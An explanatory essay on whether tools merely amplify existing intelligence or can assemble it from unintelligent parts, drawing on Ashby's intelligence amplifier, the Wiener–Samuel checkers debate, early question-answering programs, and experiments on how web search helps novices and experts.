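# Do tools only amplify intelligence, or can it be built from unintelligent parts?

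## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Intelligence amplification is the use of tools to make an already intelligent being more capable. Artificial intelligence is the attempt to build machines that solve problems themselves. Both ideas took shape in the mid-twentieth century, and many people consider them different in kind. They argue that a search engine makes an intelligent person more capable but doesn't make an unintelligent machine any more intelligent, so giving such a machine better tools will not produce machine intelligence. Intelligence here means the ability to find answers or actions that solve many kinds of problems, whether or not the solver is conscious.

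Which property of a mineral can someone determine just by looking at it: luster, mass, weight or hardness? Suppose a geologist, a pupil and a simple computer program all take this question, from an American school science test, to a search engine. The geologist already knows the answer is luster, so the search only confirms it. The pupil doesn't know the word "luster", looks it up, reads that it is the way a surface reflects light, and works out that this must be the property one can see. No page had to contain the answer, because the pupil chose what to look up and made the final inference.

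A program that copies the first result does worse. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) tested a very similar program in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*. For each of the four options, the program used a search engine to look for the question and option together in a large collection of web text, then picked the option with the best-matching sentence. It got a question about barometers right because the collection had several sentences like "Air pressure is measured with a barometer," but it got the mineral question wrong because the collection had no sentence to the effect that you can tell luster by looking.

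The researchers tried 7,787 science questions on this program and on another that measured which words tend to occur together. At least one of the two was right on about two-thirds of the questions. If two programs guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 44% of the time, so the result is less impressive than it sounds for programs that understand nothing.

### The argument

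Many people have endorsed the half of the claim that concerns people. In the winter of 2009–10, Anderson and Rainie collected the views of several hundred internet experts for *Does Google Make Us Stupid?*. One of them, the consultant Robert Lunn, compared what a great artist and a monkey can each do with a paint brush, and concluded that Google's value "will depend on what the user brings to the game". The experts chose whether to take part, so the survey shows that people held this view but is poor evidence of how many did. Kentaro Toyama drew a similar lesson from research on technology in poor countries, writing that technology is "only a magnifier of human intent and capacity" (quoted in The Jester, 2010, *Boston Review*). More recently, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals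 and concluded that AI magnifies the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones.

Edge's *The Dumb Butler* gives a typical version of the half of the claim that concerns machines. It argues that the internet has given people unprecedented access to information but cannot yet think, so people must still think for themselves.

Put together as an argument, the claim runs like this:

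1. A tool multiplies an ability that its user already has.
2. An unintelligent machine has no ability for a tool to multiply.
3. So tools leave an unintelligent machine unintelligent.
4. So anyone who wants an intelligent machine must make the intelligence some other way.

The premise about multiplication is partly theoretical. In the 1950s, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proposed an "intelligence amplifier", which raises the question of whether a device can give out more intelligence than its makers put in. Experiments can also test the premise by measuring whether search engines, and now AI assistants, help knowledgeable people more than others.

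An unintelligent machine seems, by definition, to have no intelligence for a tool to multiply. Concluding that tools leave it unintelligent requires a further assumption, that the tool never becomes part of the machine. If a machine and a search engine together answer a question that the machine alone could not, does the ability belong to the machine, the search engine or the two together? And could using a tool leave a machine more intelligent afterwards? Since real machines have different degrees of intelligence, the useful test is what a search engine does for a language model with limited ability.

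To conclude that intelligence must come "some other way" is to assume that there is another way. Philosophers have argued over whether unintelligent parts can make up an intelligent whole, and mathematicians have worked out when many weak parts add up to a strong whole.

### The terms

A *tool* is something outside a person or machine that they can use for a task, such as a notebook, a calculator or a search engine. This definition depends on what counts as outside. If someone permanently wires a calculator into a machine, it is no longer clear whether the calculator is a tool or a new part of the machine.

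In *amplification*, a tool lets its user do more, and how much more depends on an ability the user already has. In *substitution*, the tool does the work itself, so the result depends little on the user. The same tool can do either. David Ellis of York University in Toronto, another expert Anderson and Rainie quoted, expected stronger intellects to use Google creatively while others "will let Google do the thinking for them".

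Simple operations can substitute for a lot of understanding. *Web-Based Question Answering* (Azari, Horvitz and colleagues, 2012) describes AskMSR, a program from the early 2000s that answered factual questions with little more than string matching and counting. Asked who killed Abraham Lincoln, it searched the web for fragments such as "killed Abraham Lincoln", counted the short word sequences in the page summaries that came back, gave extra weight to capitalised ones because the question began with "who", and joined up those that overlapped. "John Wilkes Booth" ranked first. At TREC, an annual competition for such systems, the judges found AskMSR competitive with the best, though some of its rivals analysed grammar and consulted large dictionaries of related words. The web repeats common facts in so many phrasings that a program hardly has to understand any of them. AskMSR did, however,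 need people to write eight rules for rewording questions and fifteen filters for sorting answers.

Health questions provide a milder case. In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) simulated a "lazy" user, who accepts the first search result that gives a yes or a no, and a "diligent" one, who finds three answers and goes with the majority. The lazy user decided about as well, sometimes better. But even the lazy user did more than copy, since the simulation used a language model to read each passage and classify it as a yes, a no or neither.

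*Tool-use skill* is the ability to decide when to use a tool, put the right request to it, and read and judge what comes back. It is different from knowing the subject. *What do Web-Use Skill Differences Imply for Online Health Information Searches?* reports on 22 people who looked up health information. Nine of the ten skilled web users chose which result to open by its source. Seven of the twelve less skilled users scanned the titles and excerpts for words that caught their interest, often words unrelated to what they had searched for. The sample is tiny, but it shows what the skill consists of. The wording of the request matters too. *The Impact of Inaccurate Internet Health Information* reports that a Google search for "vaccine danger" returned no accurate sites on the first page of results.

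*Construction* means building a system that can do a task from parts that can't do it individually. It excludes systems with a person hidden among the parts. Van Gelder (2006), in *exploitation not augmentation*, distinguishes computers that are smart on their own from systems that are intelligent only because there are people "inside the box", and proposes calling the latter "intelligence exploitation". A search engine is hard to classify this way because, when it returns a sentence that a geologist wrote, it relies indirectly on the geologist's intelligence.

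The machines in question are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units, trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. It can answer questions and issue commands to tools. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Retrieval means fetching passages from a collection of documents and adding them to the model's input, so the model can use them without any change to its parameters. Reinforcement learning is training that changes the parameters so that rewarded behaviour, such as a search that leads to a right answer, becomes more likely. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

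*Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) instructs the model to reason first and, if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, to write a search query between two markers. The top results come back between another pair of markers, and the model may search any number of times before it answers. The model only writes text, so a harness detects the query, runs the search and pastes in the results.

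### McCarthy's laboratory and Engelbart's

In Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), the New York Times reporter John Markoff describes two laboratories in the 1960s, each about a mile from Stanford University, one trying to build intelligence and the other to amplify it. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted a machine that could simulate human abilities and thought it might take a decade. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, wanted technology that would make people better at intellectual work. A research community grew up around each aim, and Markoff says the two hardly speak to each other.

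Engelbart's own theory does not fit this division neatly. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defined augmentation as raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions. The means were artifacts, language, methods and training. Engelbart listed training separately because the other three are useless to someone who has not learned to work with them, so training here amounts to tool-use skill. Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplification" but later accepted it in a special sense, in which the person's native intelligence is unchanged and the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of the trained person with the artifacts, language and methods.

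Engelbart also held that human intelligence comes from organisation. He wrote that it appears to derive from the signal responses of individual nerve cells, and that arranging tools around a person continues the same process at a higher level. So the founder of the augmentation school did not think that amplifying an intelligence and constructing one rest on different principles. If he was right, the sharp distinction in the popular claim is between starting with an intelligent person and starting with unintelligent parts.

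Half a century later, Scaruffi (2018) judged in *Intelligence is not Artificial* that Engelbart's school had led to the graphical interface and the personal computer, while artificial intelligence had so far failed to deliver. Scaruffi called the search engine "amazing" as augmented intelligence and "disappointing" as artificial intelligence. But Scaruffi also complained that the web lets people solve problems without intelligence, because they can look for a solution someone else has posted instead of working one out. This complaint describes a tool replacing intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with praising the search engine for augmenting it. If a search engine can replace inference for a person, it might do some of the same for a machine.

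### A worked model

A small model helps to separate the abilities that the claim runs together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. A user faces a set of questions and knows a fraction *k* of the answers. A tool holds a fraction *r* of the rest. When the tool holds an answer that the user lacks, the user manages to extract it with probability *s*, which covers both asking well and reading well. And with probability *d* the tool spoils an answer that the user already knew, say by turning up a persuasive page that is wrong. The share of questions the user gets right is then

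score = *k*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *k*)*rs*

Without the tool the score is simply *k*. Here are four users with a tool that holds 80% of what they do not know (*r* = 0.8) and never misleads them (*d* = 0):

| User | *k* | *s* | Score alone | Score with tool | Gain in points | Gain in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, skilled with the tool | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.144 | 18% |
| Novice, skilled with the tool | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.804 | 0.504 | 168% |
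| Novice, poor with the tool | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.468 | 0.168 | 56% |
| Novice, no skill with the tool | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 0% |

The skilled novice gains more than three times as many points as the expert because the novice has more to find out. Even the clumsy novice gains slightly more than the expert. But a user with no tool-use skill gains nothing, however good the tool is.

The claim is right that something gets multiplied, and that zero times anything is zero. In this model, though, tools multiply *s*, the user's skill with the tool, and not *k*, the knowledge the user started with. An ignorant machine could gain a great deal if it had some of that skill, and AskMSR got a useful amount of it from counting words. In people, skill and knowledge probably go together to some degree, since knowing a subject helps one judge a page about it, but the model leaves that out.

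What a low *s* looks like in practice is clear from the science questions. Clark and colleagues assembled a collection of 14 million sentences and estimated from a sample that it mentioned knowledge relevant to 95% of their hard questions. When they connected the sentence-matching program to this collection, it scored about as well as random guessing. Most of the knowledge was there and the program could not extract it. (The test was harsh, as the hard questions were by definition ones that this program had failed with an earlier collection.)

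Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, report results for a better reader. Their system Aristo, which combined retrieval with language models, scored 91.6% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade exam. They also examined 30 questions from their wider set that Aristo got wrong. In 57% of them, the search had found nothing to support the right answer, and in only 13% did Aristo have good support for the right answer and still choose another. The main limit for this system was now finding relevant text rather than reading it. Not all of the improvement came from *s*, because the language models also brought knowledge of their own, which raised *k*.

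The spoiling term *d* matters most for people who already know a lot, because they have more right answers to lose. The expert in the table would be better off without the tool if it spoiled more than 18% of known answers, while the threshold for the clumsy novice is 56%. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues saw signs of the effect when they gave passages from Google to five language models. On questions about COVID-19, which the models already answered well, four of the five did worse with the passages than without, though with only 50 questions the declines were not statistically significant. In a separate test with three passages at a time, accuracy dropped significantly when all three were wrong.

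Whether a tool narrows or widens the gap between two users can also depend on whether gains are measured in points or in proportion. Suppose one user goes from 10% to 20% with a tool and another goes from 50% to 70%. The stronger user gained more points, and the gap grew from 40 points to 50. But the weaker user's score doubled while the other's rose by two-fifths, so the ratio between them fell from 5 to 3.5. A tool that strictly multiplied ability would give every user the same proportional gain and the most able user the largest gain in points. Tests also have a ceiling, so someone who starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points. Measuring the share of missing answers that a user recovers avoids this problem. In the model with *d* = 0, that share equals *rs*, which is 72% for both the expert and the skilled novice, and 24% for the clumsy novice.

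## Can a device give out more intelligence than was put into it?

A crane does far more work than its driver puts into the controls. Ashby similarly wanted devices that, "supplied with a little intelligence, will emit a lot", and explained how they could work in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956). He saw little hope in waiting for a genius to solve society's problems, because intelligence tests had found few adults with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. He pointed out that the Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the great increase in physical power came when Watt's steam engine tapped the energy in fuel.

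### Selection and its measure

Ashby declined to discuss what intelligence really is and asked instead where people can find answers to their problems. He replied that answers are everywhere. For example, the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings of that length, or about 2⁷³, so 73 binary digits are enough to encode the equation. Each collision in the air can be treated as a binary digit, depending on whether a molecule turns left or right. By Ashby's calculation, the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air then spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second.

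They spell out cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as often, and every other wrong equation of that length. A child who doodles symbols also writes wrong equations along with right ones. After learning some mathematics, the child becomes more selective and writes fewer equations, leaving out the wrong ones. Ashby concluded that people are mistaken to admire geniuses for producing new ideas, since a kaleidoscope can produce them in any quantity. The rare ability is picking out the good ones. On this view, solving a problem means selecting a right answer from a set of possibilities.

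Selection is measured in bits. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so picking one thing from *N* takes log₂ *N* bits. Picking a card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, and picking the equation from all strings of its length takes about 73. Answering the four-option question about the mineral takes 2.

### The stoker and the secretary

An obvious objection is that a machine can do no more than its designer, because it can select only what the designer made it select. Ashby compared this to something medieval engineers must often have said, that no machine worked by a man can give out more work than he puts in. Yet one stoker can keep all the wheels of a factory turning without violating the law of conservation of energy. The stoker uses a little energy to lift coal into the furnace, and burning the coal releases the much larger amount stored in it.

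A designer could likewise use a small selection to trigger a large one. Gardeners do this when they choose a sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil, and so do company directors when they appoint a manager to hire the staff. Ashby gives the example of someone who needs to phone a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Deciding on Green is a selection of one from two, or 1 bit. A secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, so the 1-bit choice has determined a selection of log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits.

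The other 14.6 bits of selection happened before the call, when something narrowed 50,000 subscribers down to the two plumbers the caller knew. The directory then turned a name into a number, which it could do because the telephone company had recorded whose number is whose. So the directory stores other people's selections, and the secretary needs little more than the alphabet to use it.

Ashby would not have disputed this. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), he set an absolute limit: the total selection made in stages cannot exceed the sum of the selections made at each stage. Someone who makes a 2-bit selection from a pack of cards and then a 3-bit one has not yet narrowed the pack to one card, because that takes 5.7 bits. The other 0.7 bits must come from somewhere. Amplifiers, he explained, mostly work by "supplementation", drawing on a plentiful outside supply. His basic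 example was a boy who can lift heavy weights because his father lifts them for him. A crane's designer should remember that it does not really amplify anything, though its user can safely forget this.

Two of his other examples have the same structure. In one, a man whose electrical apparatus is disturbed by an unsteady mains supply picks a voltage stabiliser from a catalogue of three items. In the other, someone who would have to correct a water bath's temperature 100 times a day builds a thermostat instead.

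| Example | Selection put in | Selection that results | Where the rest comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone call | 1 bit | 15.6 bits | What the caller already knew, and the directory |
| Catalogue | 1.6 bits (one item of three) | Hundreds of voltage corrections a second | The manufacturer's design, and the voltage itself |
| Thermostat | 1,000 bits (an assumed cost of building it) | 36,500 bits a year | The temperature of the water at each moment |

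The thermostat amplifies selection about 36 times in its first year. Its supplementary source differs from the directory because nobody had to work out the 36,500 corrections in advance. The information comes from the water as it warms and cools. A device can therefore get information directly from the world as well as from other people's stored work.

### A machine that searches until it can rest

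The thermostat's designer knows what it should do when the water is too cold, but Ashby also wanted a machine that could find a solution its designer did not know. He proposed connecting two systems so that each affects the other. The first is the system to be corrected, such as an economy. The second, the selector, keeps changing the first unless its instruments show that the desired condition holds. The pair can therefore come to rest only in a state that meets the condition. The designer has to specify the condition but not the state that achieves it.

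Ashby connected the selector to a source of random variation, such as a noisy vacuum tube, so that the designer would not have to supply all the solutions to be tried. The selector lets the random changes through while the condition is unmet and blocks them once it is met.

Ashby had built a small machine of this type, the homeostat. Its four electrical units each had a needle and influenced one another. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine switched to new internal connections, which he had taken from a table of random numbers. There were about 300,000 possible combinations, and he did not know in advance which ones would work.

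*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) compares the homeostat with an ordinary automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level. If a mechanic connects the automatic pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it keeps making every roll worse. A homeostat connected the wrong way round would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing deviation would trigger new connections, and it would keep changing them until the aeroplane levelled out. Ashby also tried a complication that he had not thought of until after he finished the machine. He joined two of its moving magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, and it searched until it found settings that restored stability. When the operator removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, which showed that the new settings depended on the fibre.

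The homeostat is a real but modest example of a device that finds something its designer had not worked out. Picking one combination from 300,000 takes about 18 bits of selection, and the machine presumably did less, since more than one combination would work. It could also do nothing except bring its needles to rest. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky praised Ashby's discussion of search but doubted that this principle was useful. It seemed to him little more than a machine's ability "to search until something stops it".

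### The cost of searching

Minsky also pointed out that any problem with a test for a right answer is trivial in one sense, because a machine can try every possibility until one passes, but this can take too long. He estimated that all possible games of checkers involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices, and those of chess about 10¹²⁰, far too many for any conceivable computer to try.

Ashby devoted the second half of his paper to this problem. His first example was a chess position in which each side has ten men and each man can move to about six squares. He multiplied the men's options together to get 6¹⁰ possibilities at each step, and 6⁴⁰ for two moves by each side. Checking them at a million a second would take about 400 million billion years. Ashby called the estimate crude, and for chess it is much too high, because a player moves only one man per turn. Each turn therefore offers 60 moves, which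 gives 60⁴, or about 13 million, sequences. Checking these at the same speed would take 13 seconds. But every further turn multiplies the time by 60, so looking four moves ahead for each side would take about five years, and looking six moves ahead would take about 70 million years.

Several things can shorten a search. One is searching in a model instead of the world. Leverrier and Adams located Neptune with pencil and paper in a few months, while a telescope search might have taken a lifetime. Another is continuity. If small changes to a design make small changes to its quality, an engineer can improve it step by step without testing every version. Past experience can also rule out regions where solutions are unlikely. In a small example of Ashby's, knowing how the solutions cluster cuts the average search from about 3.6 trials to 2.4. All three shortcuts bring in knowledge that the random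 source lacks. Leverrier and Adams, for example, could use a model only because they knew the law of gravitation.

Ashby thought the most powerful shortcut was to find the parts of an answer separately. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and a thief who can tell only whether the lock opens may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief needs at most 10 tries per dial, or 40 in total. In general, finding the right values for *n* parts with *k* possible values each takes up to *k*ⁿ trials if they must all be right at once, but only *k* × *n* if they can be found one at a time. The last row of the table is Ashby's own example, and all the times assume one trial a second.

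| Parts and values | All parts at once | One part at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 parts, 10 values each | 10,000 trials, under 3 hours | 40 trials, 40 seconds |
| 10 parts, 10 values each | 10 billion trials, about 317 years | 100 trials, under 2 minutes |
| 1,000 parts, 100 values each | 10²⁰⁰⁰ trials, about 10¹⁹⁹³ years | 100,000 trials, just over a day |

A faster machine barely helps with the impossible case. Ashby calculated that testing a million combinations every microsecond would only cut the time from 10¹⁹⁹³ years to about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years.

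The clicks matter because they give the thief information about each part. A real problem provides similar information only to the extent that its parts act independently. Ashby argued that most parts of the world do, since turning a page does not change the lights or move the table. He hoped that the same was true of economies, but admitted that nobody had studied the question properly. His own example of an economic problem involves choosing the level of investment in heavy industry and the difference between skilled and unskilled wages, and the best value of one seems very likely to depend on the other.

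Minsky was also less optimistic about gradual improvement. In hard problems, he wrote, a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one, so a machine that takes small steps wanders about without learning anything. Ashby accepted that chess is like this but thought it unrepresentative of the problems that matter.

An even faster method is to divide the possibilities in half repeatedly. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Examining them individually is hopeless, but someone who could ask each second which half contains the atom would find it in just over four minutes, since log₂ 10⁷³ is about 243. However, someone or something has to answer those questions, and whoever can always tell which half contains the atom practically knows where it is already. A test that only recognises the right answer on sight can't identify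 the correct half. Halving therefore gets an answer quickly from a source that already has it, but does not shorten the search when there is no such source.

### Can a program outplay its programmer?

*To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, published in Scientific American in February 1950, said that a chess machine might defeat the designer of its program. Ashby's 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?", connected the question to an old argument for the existence of God, which assumes that nothing can contain more design than its maker put into it. According to the introduction to a reprint of his papers, *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby replied that a machine can gain more design than its designer gave it if it can use information from its own experience. The environment that supplies the experience then counts as a second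 designer.

Krippendorff, in *Intelligence Amplification*, applies this to chess. If the programmer lists every good move, the computer can't play better than the programmer. If the computer works out more alternatives than the programmer could, remembers what succeeded and failed, and decides better and faster, it can become the stronger player.

By 1960 a checkers program could beat the person who wrote it, and two people who agreed on the facts drew opposite conclusions about whether it had given out more intelligence than was put into it. In May of that year, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, attacked the popular belief that a machine can give out only what someone put into it. Wiener (1960) wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His evidence was programs that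 scored each possible move on several factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and adjusted the weight of each factor after studying which weights went with won games. After 10 to 20 hours, such a program could clearly beat its programmer, though it remained clumsy in the endgame.

Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program of this kind, replied in the same journal in September that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or derived from those by the programmer's rules. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage.

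Yet Samuel himself had reported that his program learned to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of playing time. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* lists what he gave it: the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of factors that might matter. He did not tell it how much weight each factor deserved, or even whether the factor was good or bad to have, because he did not know. Samuel therefore put in the program's aim and the factors it considered, but not the weights that made it better than he was. One could say that he put the weights in indirectly, since they follow from the rules and the learning procedure, but then anyone who teaches a child the rules of arithmetic has also put in every theorem the child later proves.

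The two were mostly arguing about different things. Wiener was talking about what machines can do and whether people will understand it in time to intervene, while Samuel was talking about whether machines have purposes of their own. Two decades later, in comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's worries about automation "almost paranoid", but readily accepted that computers would take over many tasks once thought to belong to people. The exchange supports Wiener's view that a device can give out more ability than its designer has, and the best evidence for this comes from Samuel.

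Checkers also shows that counting bits leaves out processing. Ashby's *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961) holds that people and computers alike can select better than chance only as a result of "information received and processed". Bits measure only the information received. The rules of checkers already determine the best move in every position, so a player who knows the rules has all the information needed to find it and lacks only the processing. The outside source that makes an amplifier possible can therefore also be computing time.

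### Is intelligence only selection?

Ashby's best evidence that intelligence might be the ability to select correctly is the intelligence test. In one item, an examiner shows a child a toy car, a dog and a shoe, hides them, covers the dog, and asks what is under the cover. The child has to select the right word from all possible words. The problems in puzzle books are similar, and Ashby found it hard to think of any problem that does not come down to a selection.

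Describing a solution as a selection is hard to fault, but the number of bits selected is a poor measure of how much intelligence the solution takes. Looking up a telephone number is a 15.6-bit selection that hardly anyone would call clever, while deciding whether a mathematical conjecture is true is a 1-bit selection that can occupy mathematicians for centuries. A sieve makes an enormous number of correct selections without understanding anything. If intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, the sieve, the directory and the thermostat have next to none, however many bits they select, because each handles only one kind. Ashby showed that selection can be amplified, but getting from there to intelligence takes a further step.

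Ashby was also too quick to dismiss the production of ideas. Someone trying to get the equation out of the air would have to examine some 10²² strings for each correct one. Mathematicians do better because they propose very few candidates, most of them sensible. Even if this counts as selection, because their training rules out the nonsense before they write it down, much of the intelligent work takes place in the part that generates ideas, which Ashby thought a noisy vacuum tube could replace.

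The selecting half needs a criterion for what counts as right. In Krippendorff's definition of an intelligence amplifier, this criterion comes from outside, and intelligence enters the system through the choice of criterion and the construction of the machine. (Natural selection is an exception, since organisms survive or die without anyone choosing a criterion.) For his imagined economic machine, Ashby suggested fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year, but a police state could meet all three. Wiener warned about this kind of mistake with the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. He urged people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want.

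Many questions also have no easy test for the right answer. Someone who doesn't know who killed Lincoln can't recognise the right name by looking at it, whereas a thief knows when a lock has opened. AskMSR therefore treated the most frequent answer as the right one. People devised that test, and it works only when the right answer appears on the web more often than any wrong one.

### What an amplifier needs from its user

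Ashby's amplifiers do not multiply an ability their user already has, so they contradict the premise behind the claim that tools cannot help an unintelligent machine. The power in the factory comes from the coal, and doubling the stoker's strength would not double the heat in each shovelful. The crane driver's effort moves only the controls, not the load. An amplifier still needs the right input, because a caller who picks the worse plumber will reach him just as efficiently. But the input can be as small as one bit, and it can come from someone other than the machine, such as a designer who chose the test years earlier.

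The sentence-matching program got the barometer question right in this way. The 2 bits it needed came from sentences other people had written, and the researchers supplied the matching rule. A machine with no knowledge of its own can therefore be right whenever its source contains the answer in a form its test can pick out. How much such a machine can do depends on how many kinds of question its source and test together cover.

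## Do search engines help knowledgeable people more than others?

Searching the web for facts usually helps novices more than experts, because novices have more to look up. When people have to work the answer out, novices with a search engine often remain far behind experts. Experts may gain more from searching, or they may simply have started further ahead, and several of the experiments can't show which.

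### Looking up a fact and solving a problem

Xiromeriti and Newton (2024), in *Solving Not Answering*, wanted to write exam questions that students could not simply google. They rewrote ordinary multiple-choice questions as problems in everyday language, each leaving out a piece of knowledge that the solver would need. To take an invented example, "Which chromosome carries the gene for haemophilia?" is easy to look up. A rewritten version might describe a boy who bleeds for hours after small cuts, as his mother's brother did, and ask how likely his parents' next son is to have the same condition. To get the answer, one-half, the solver has to recognise haemophilia and know that a mother can pass it on through one of her two X chromosomes.

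In the first experiment, in the summer of 2022, the researchers gave 17 neuroscience questions to students of unrelated subjects, with at most 90 seconds for each question. Some groups answered from memory, while the researchers told the others to "cheat" by any means they liked, which nearly always meant Google. Each group had only 12 or 13 people. Searching more than doubled the score on the factual questions, from 24% to 53.4%. On the rewritten questions, it raised the score only from 13.2% to 18.6%, which was not statistically significant.

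The second experiment used genetics questions from a textbook and British school-leaving exams. It compared novices with students of relevant subjects, whom the researchers called experts, in groups of 20. This time people who could search earned a small bonus for each right answer, so that novices would not give up. With search, novices got 73.3% of the factual questions right, and experts no longer had a significant lead. On the rewritten questions, novices with search got 23% right, while experts with search got 51.5%.

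| Who answered | Type of question | Score without search | Score with search | Gain as a share of what they missed without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience novices | Factual | 24% | 53.4% | 39% |
| Neuroscience novices | Rewritten as a problem | 13.2% | 18.6% | 6% |
| Genetics experts | Factual | 53.3% | 67.5% | 30% |
| Genetics experts | Rewritten as a problem | 40% | 51.5% | 19% |

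The 73.3% figure probably overstates how well novices do on a typical textbook question. The researchers kept ten of their original 20 questions, partly because novices had done much better on those ten with search than without it. The experts' scores are also slightly uncertain, because the statistical test reported with them appears to cover 17 questions, not the ten in this experiment.

In the table, experts seem to gain more than novices from searching when there is a problem to solve, but the table compares different subjects and different questions. Xiromeriti and Newton compared the gains directly within the genetics experiment. On the rewritten questions, searching raised scores somewhat and experts did much better than novices, but there was no sign that experts gained more from searching. A test with ten questions could detect only a large difference, so this is weak evidence that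 the gains were equal. Still, most of the experts' lead on these problems came from what they knew before they searched.

### Novices who did solve the problem

Novices sometimes do much better when they have more than 90 seconds. *Consulting Dr. Google* (Siebenhaar and Alpers, 2026) describes two experiments in Germany with 243 and 252 adults, none of whom had studied psychology or medicine. Each person read a description of someone's symptoms and answered seven questions about what was wrong and how to treat it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to search the internet or rely on memory.

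One description was of social phobia, which few people recognise. In the first experiment, 9% of the people without the internet named the disorder, compared with 59% of those who searched. In the second, the figures were 31% and 74%. Like the rewritten genetics questions, the description used plain words and left out the technical term that would have made the search easy, yet many people with no training found it. They had more time, as the researchers threw out the results of anyone who finished the whole experiment in under ten minutes. Health websites also tend to list symptoms in plain language, so a description of symptoms probably works better as a search query than a genetics problem does.

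Searching made no significant difference to the answers about depression, which most people already knew something about. People without the internet got about 80% of those questions right, against only about 60% for social phobia. With the internet, they scored 76% to 84% on both. Searching therefore brought their knowledge of an obscure disorder up to the level of their knowledge of a familiar one. (It didn't help with everything unfamiliar. In the second experiment, people got about 70% of the questions on anorexia right with or without it.)

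Lau and Coiera (2008), in *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, found a similar pattern among 211 Australian undergraduates, who answered health questions, searched the web, and answered again. Overall, correct answers rose from 61.2% to 82.0%. The share of students who were right about whether vitamin C helps to prevent colds rose from 20% to 61%. The share who were right about whether a family history of breast cancer raises a woman's risk stayed at 89%.

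These results overstate how much search engines help in general. The students could use only a search engine that covered three reputable medical sources, and the researchers left out cases in which someone still answered "don't know" after searching. Also, no comparison group answered twice without searching. In an earlier experiment, clinicians used the same search engine on harder clinical questions and improved from 29% to 50% correct. Both groups gained 21 points, which doesn't support the idea that search engines help experts more, though the comparison is rough because the questions differed.

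### Right answers that searching spoils

Of the 928 answers that Lau and Coiera analysed, 44 (4.7%) came from students who were right before searching and wrong afterwards. Those 44 were about 8% of the answers that had been right before searching.

Doctors did worse by this measure when they searched the research literature. In *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches* (McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues, 2013), about 110 primary care physicians answered 14 yes-or-no questions about treatments. Each then searched PubMed, a database of medical research papers, for four of the questions, normally two they had got right and two they had got wrong. The share of right answers to these questions rose from 50% to about 60%. The physicians corrected 39% of their wrong answers but also abandoned 18% of their right ones. On questions they answered twice without searching,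 they abandoned only about 6% of their right answers, so the searches caused most of the switches from right to wrong.

These rates imply that searching helps less the more a doctor already knows. The physicians originally got 62% of all the questions right. If they had searched for every question and changed their answers at the same rates, their score would have risen by only about 3 points. A doctor who knew more than about 68% of the answers would have done better not to search at all. This is a rough estimate, because more knowledgeable doctors are probably better at ignoring a misleading paper, and doctors can skip the search when they are sure of an answer. But it shows how a tool can help less knowledgeable people and hurt more knowledgeable ones, instead of multiplying what each of them knows.

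### Where knowledge enters a search

Knowing a subject makes people better at searching for information about it, though experts don't always gain more than others. *The Influence of Medical Expertise and Information Search Skills* (Chevalier and Dosso, 2025) compared 10 medical students and residents with 10 computer science students at the University of Toulouse. The medical group averaged 5 on a ten-question medical quiz and the computer scientists averaged 0.5, but the computer scientists rated their search skills higher. Everyone did three web search tasks with no time limit.

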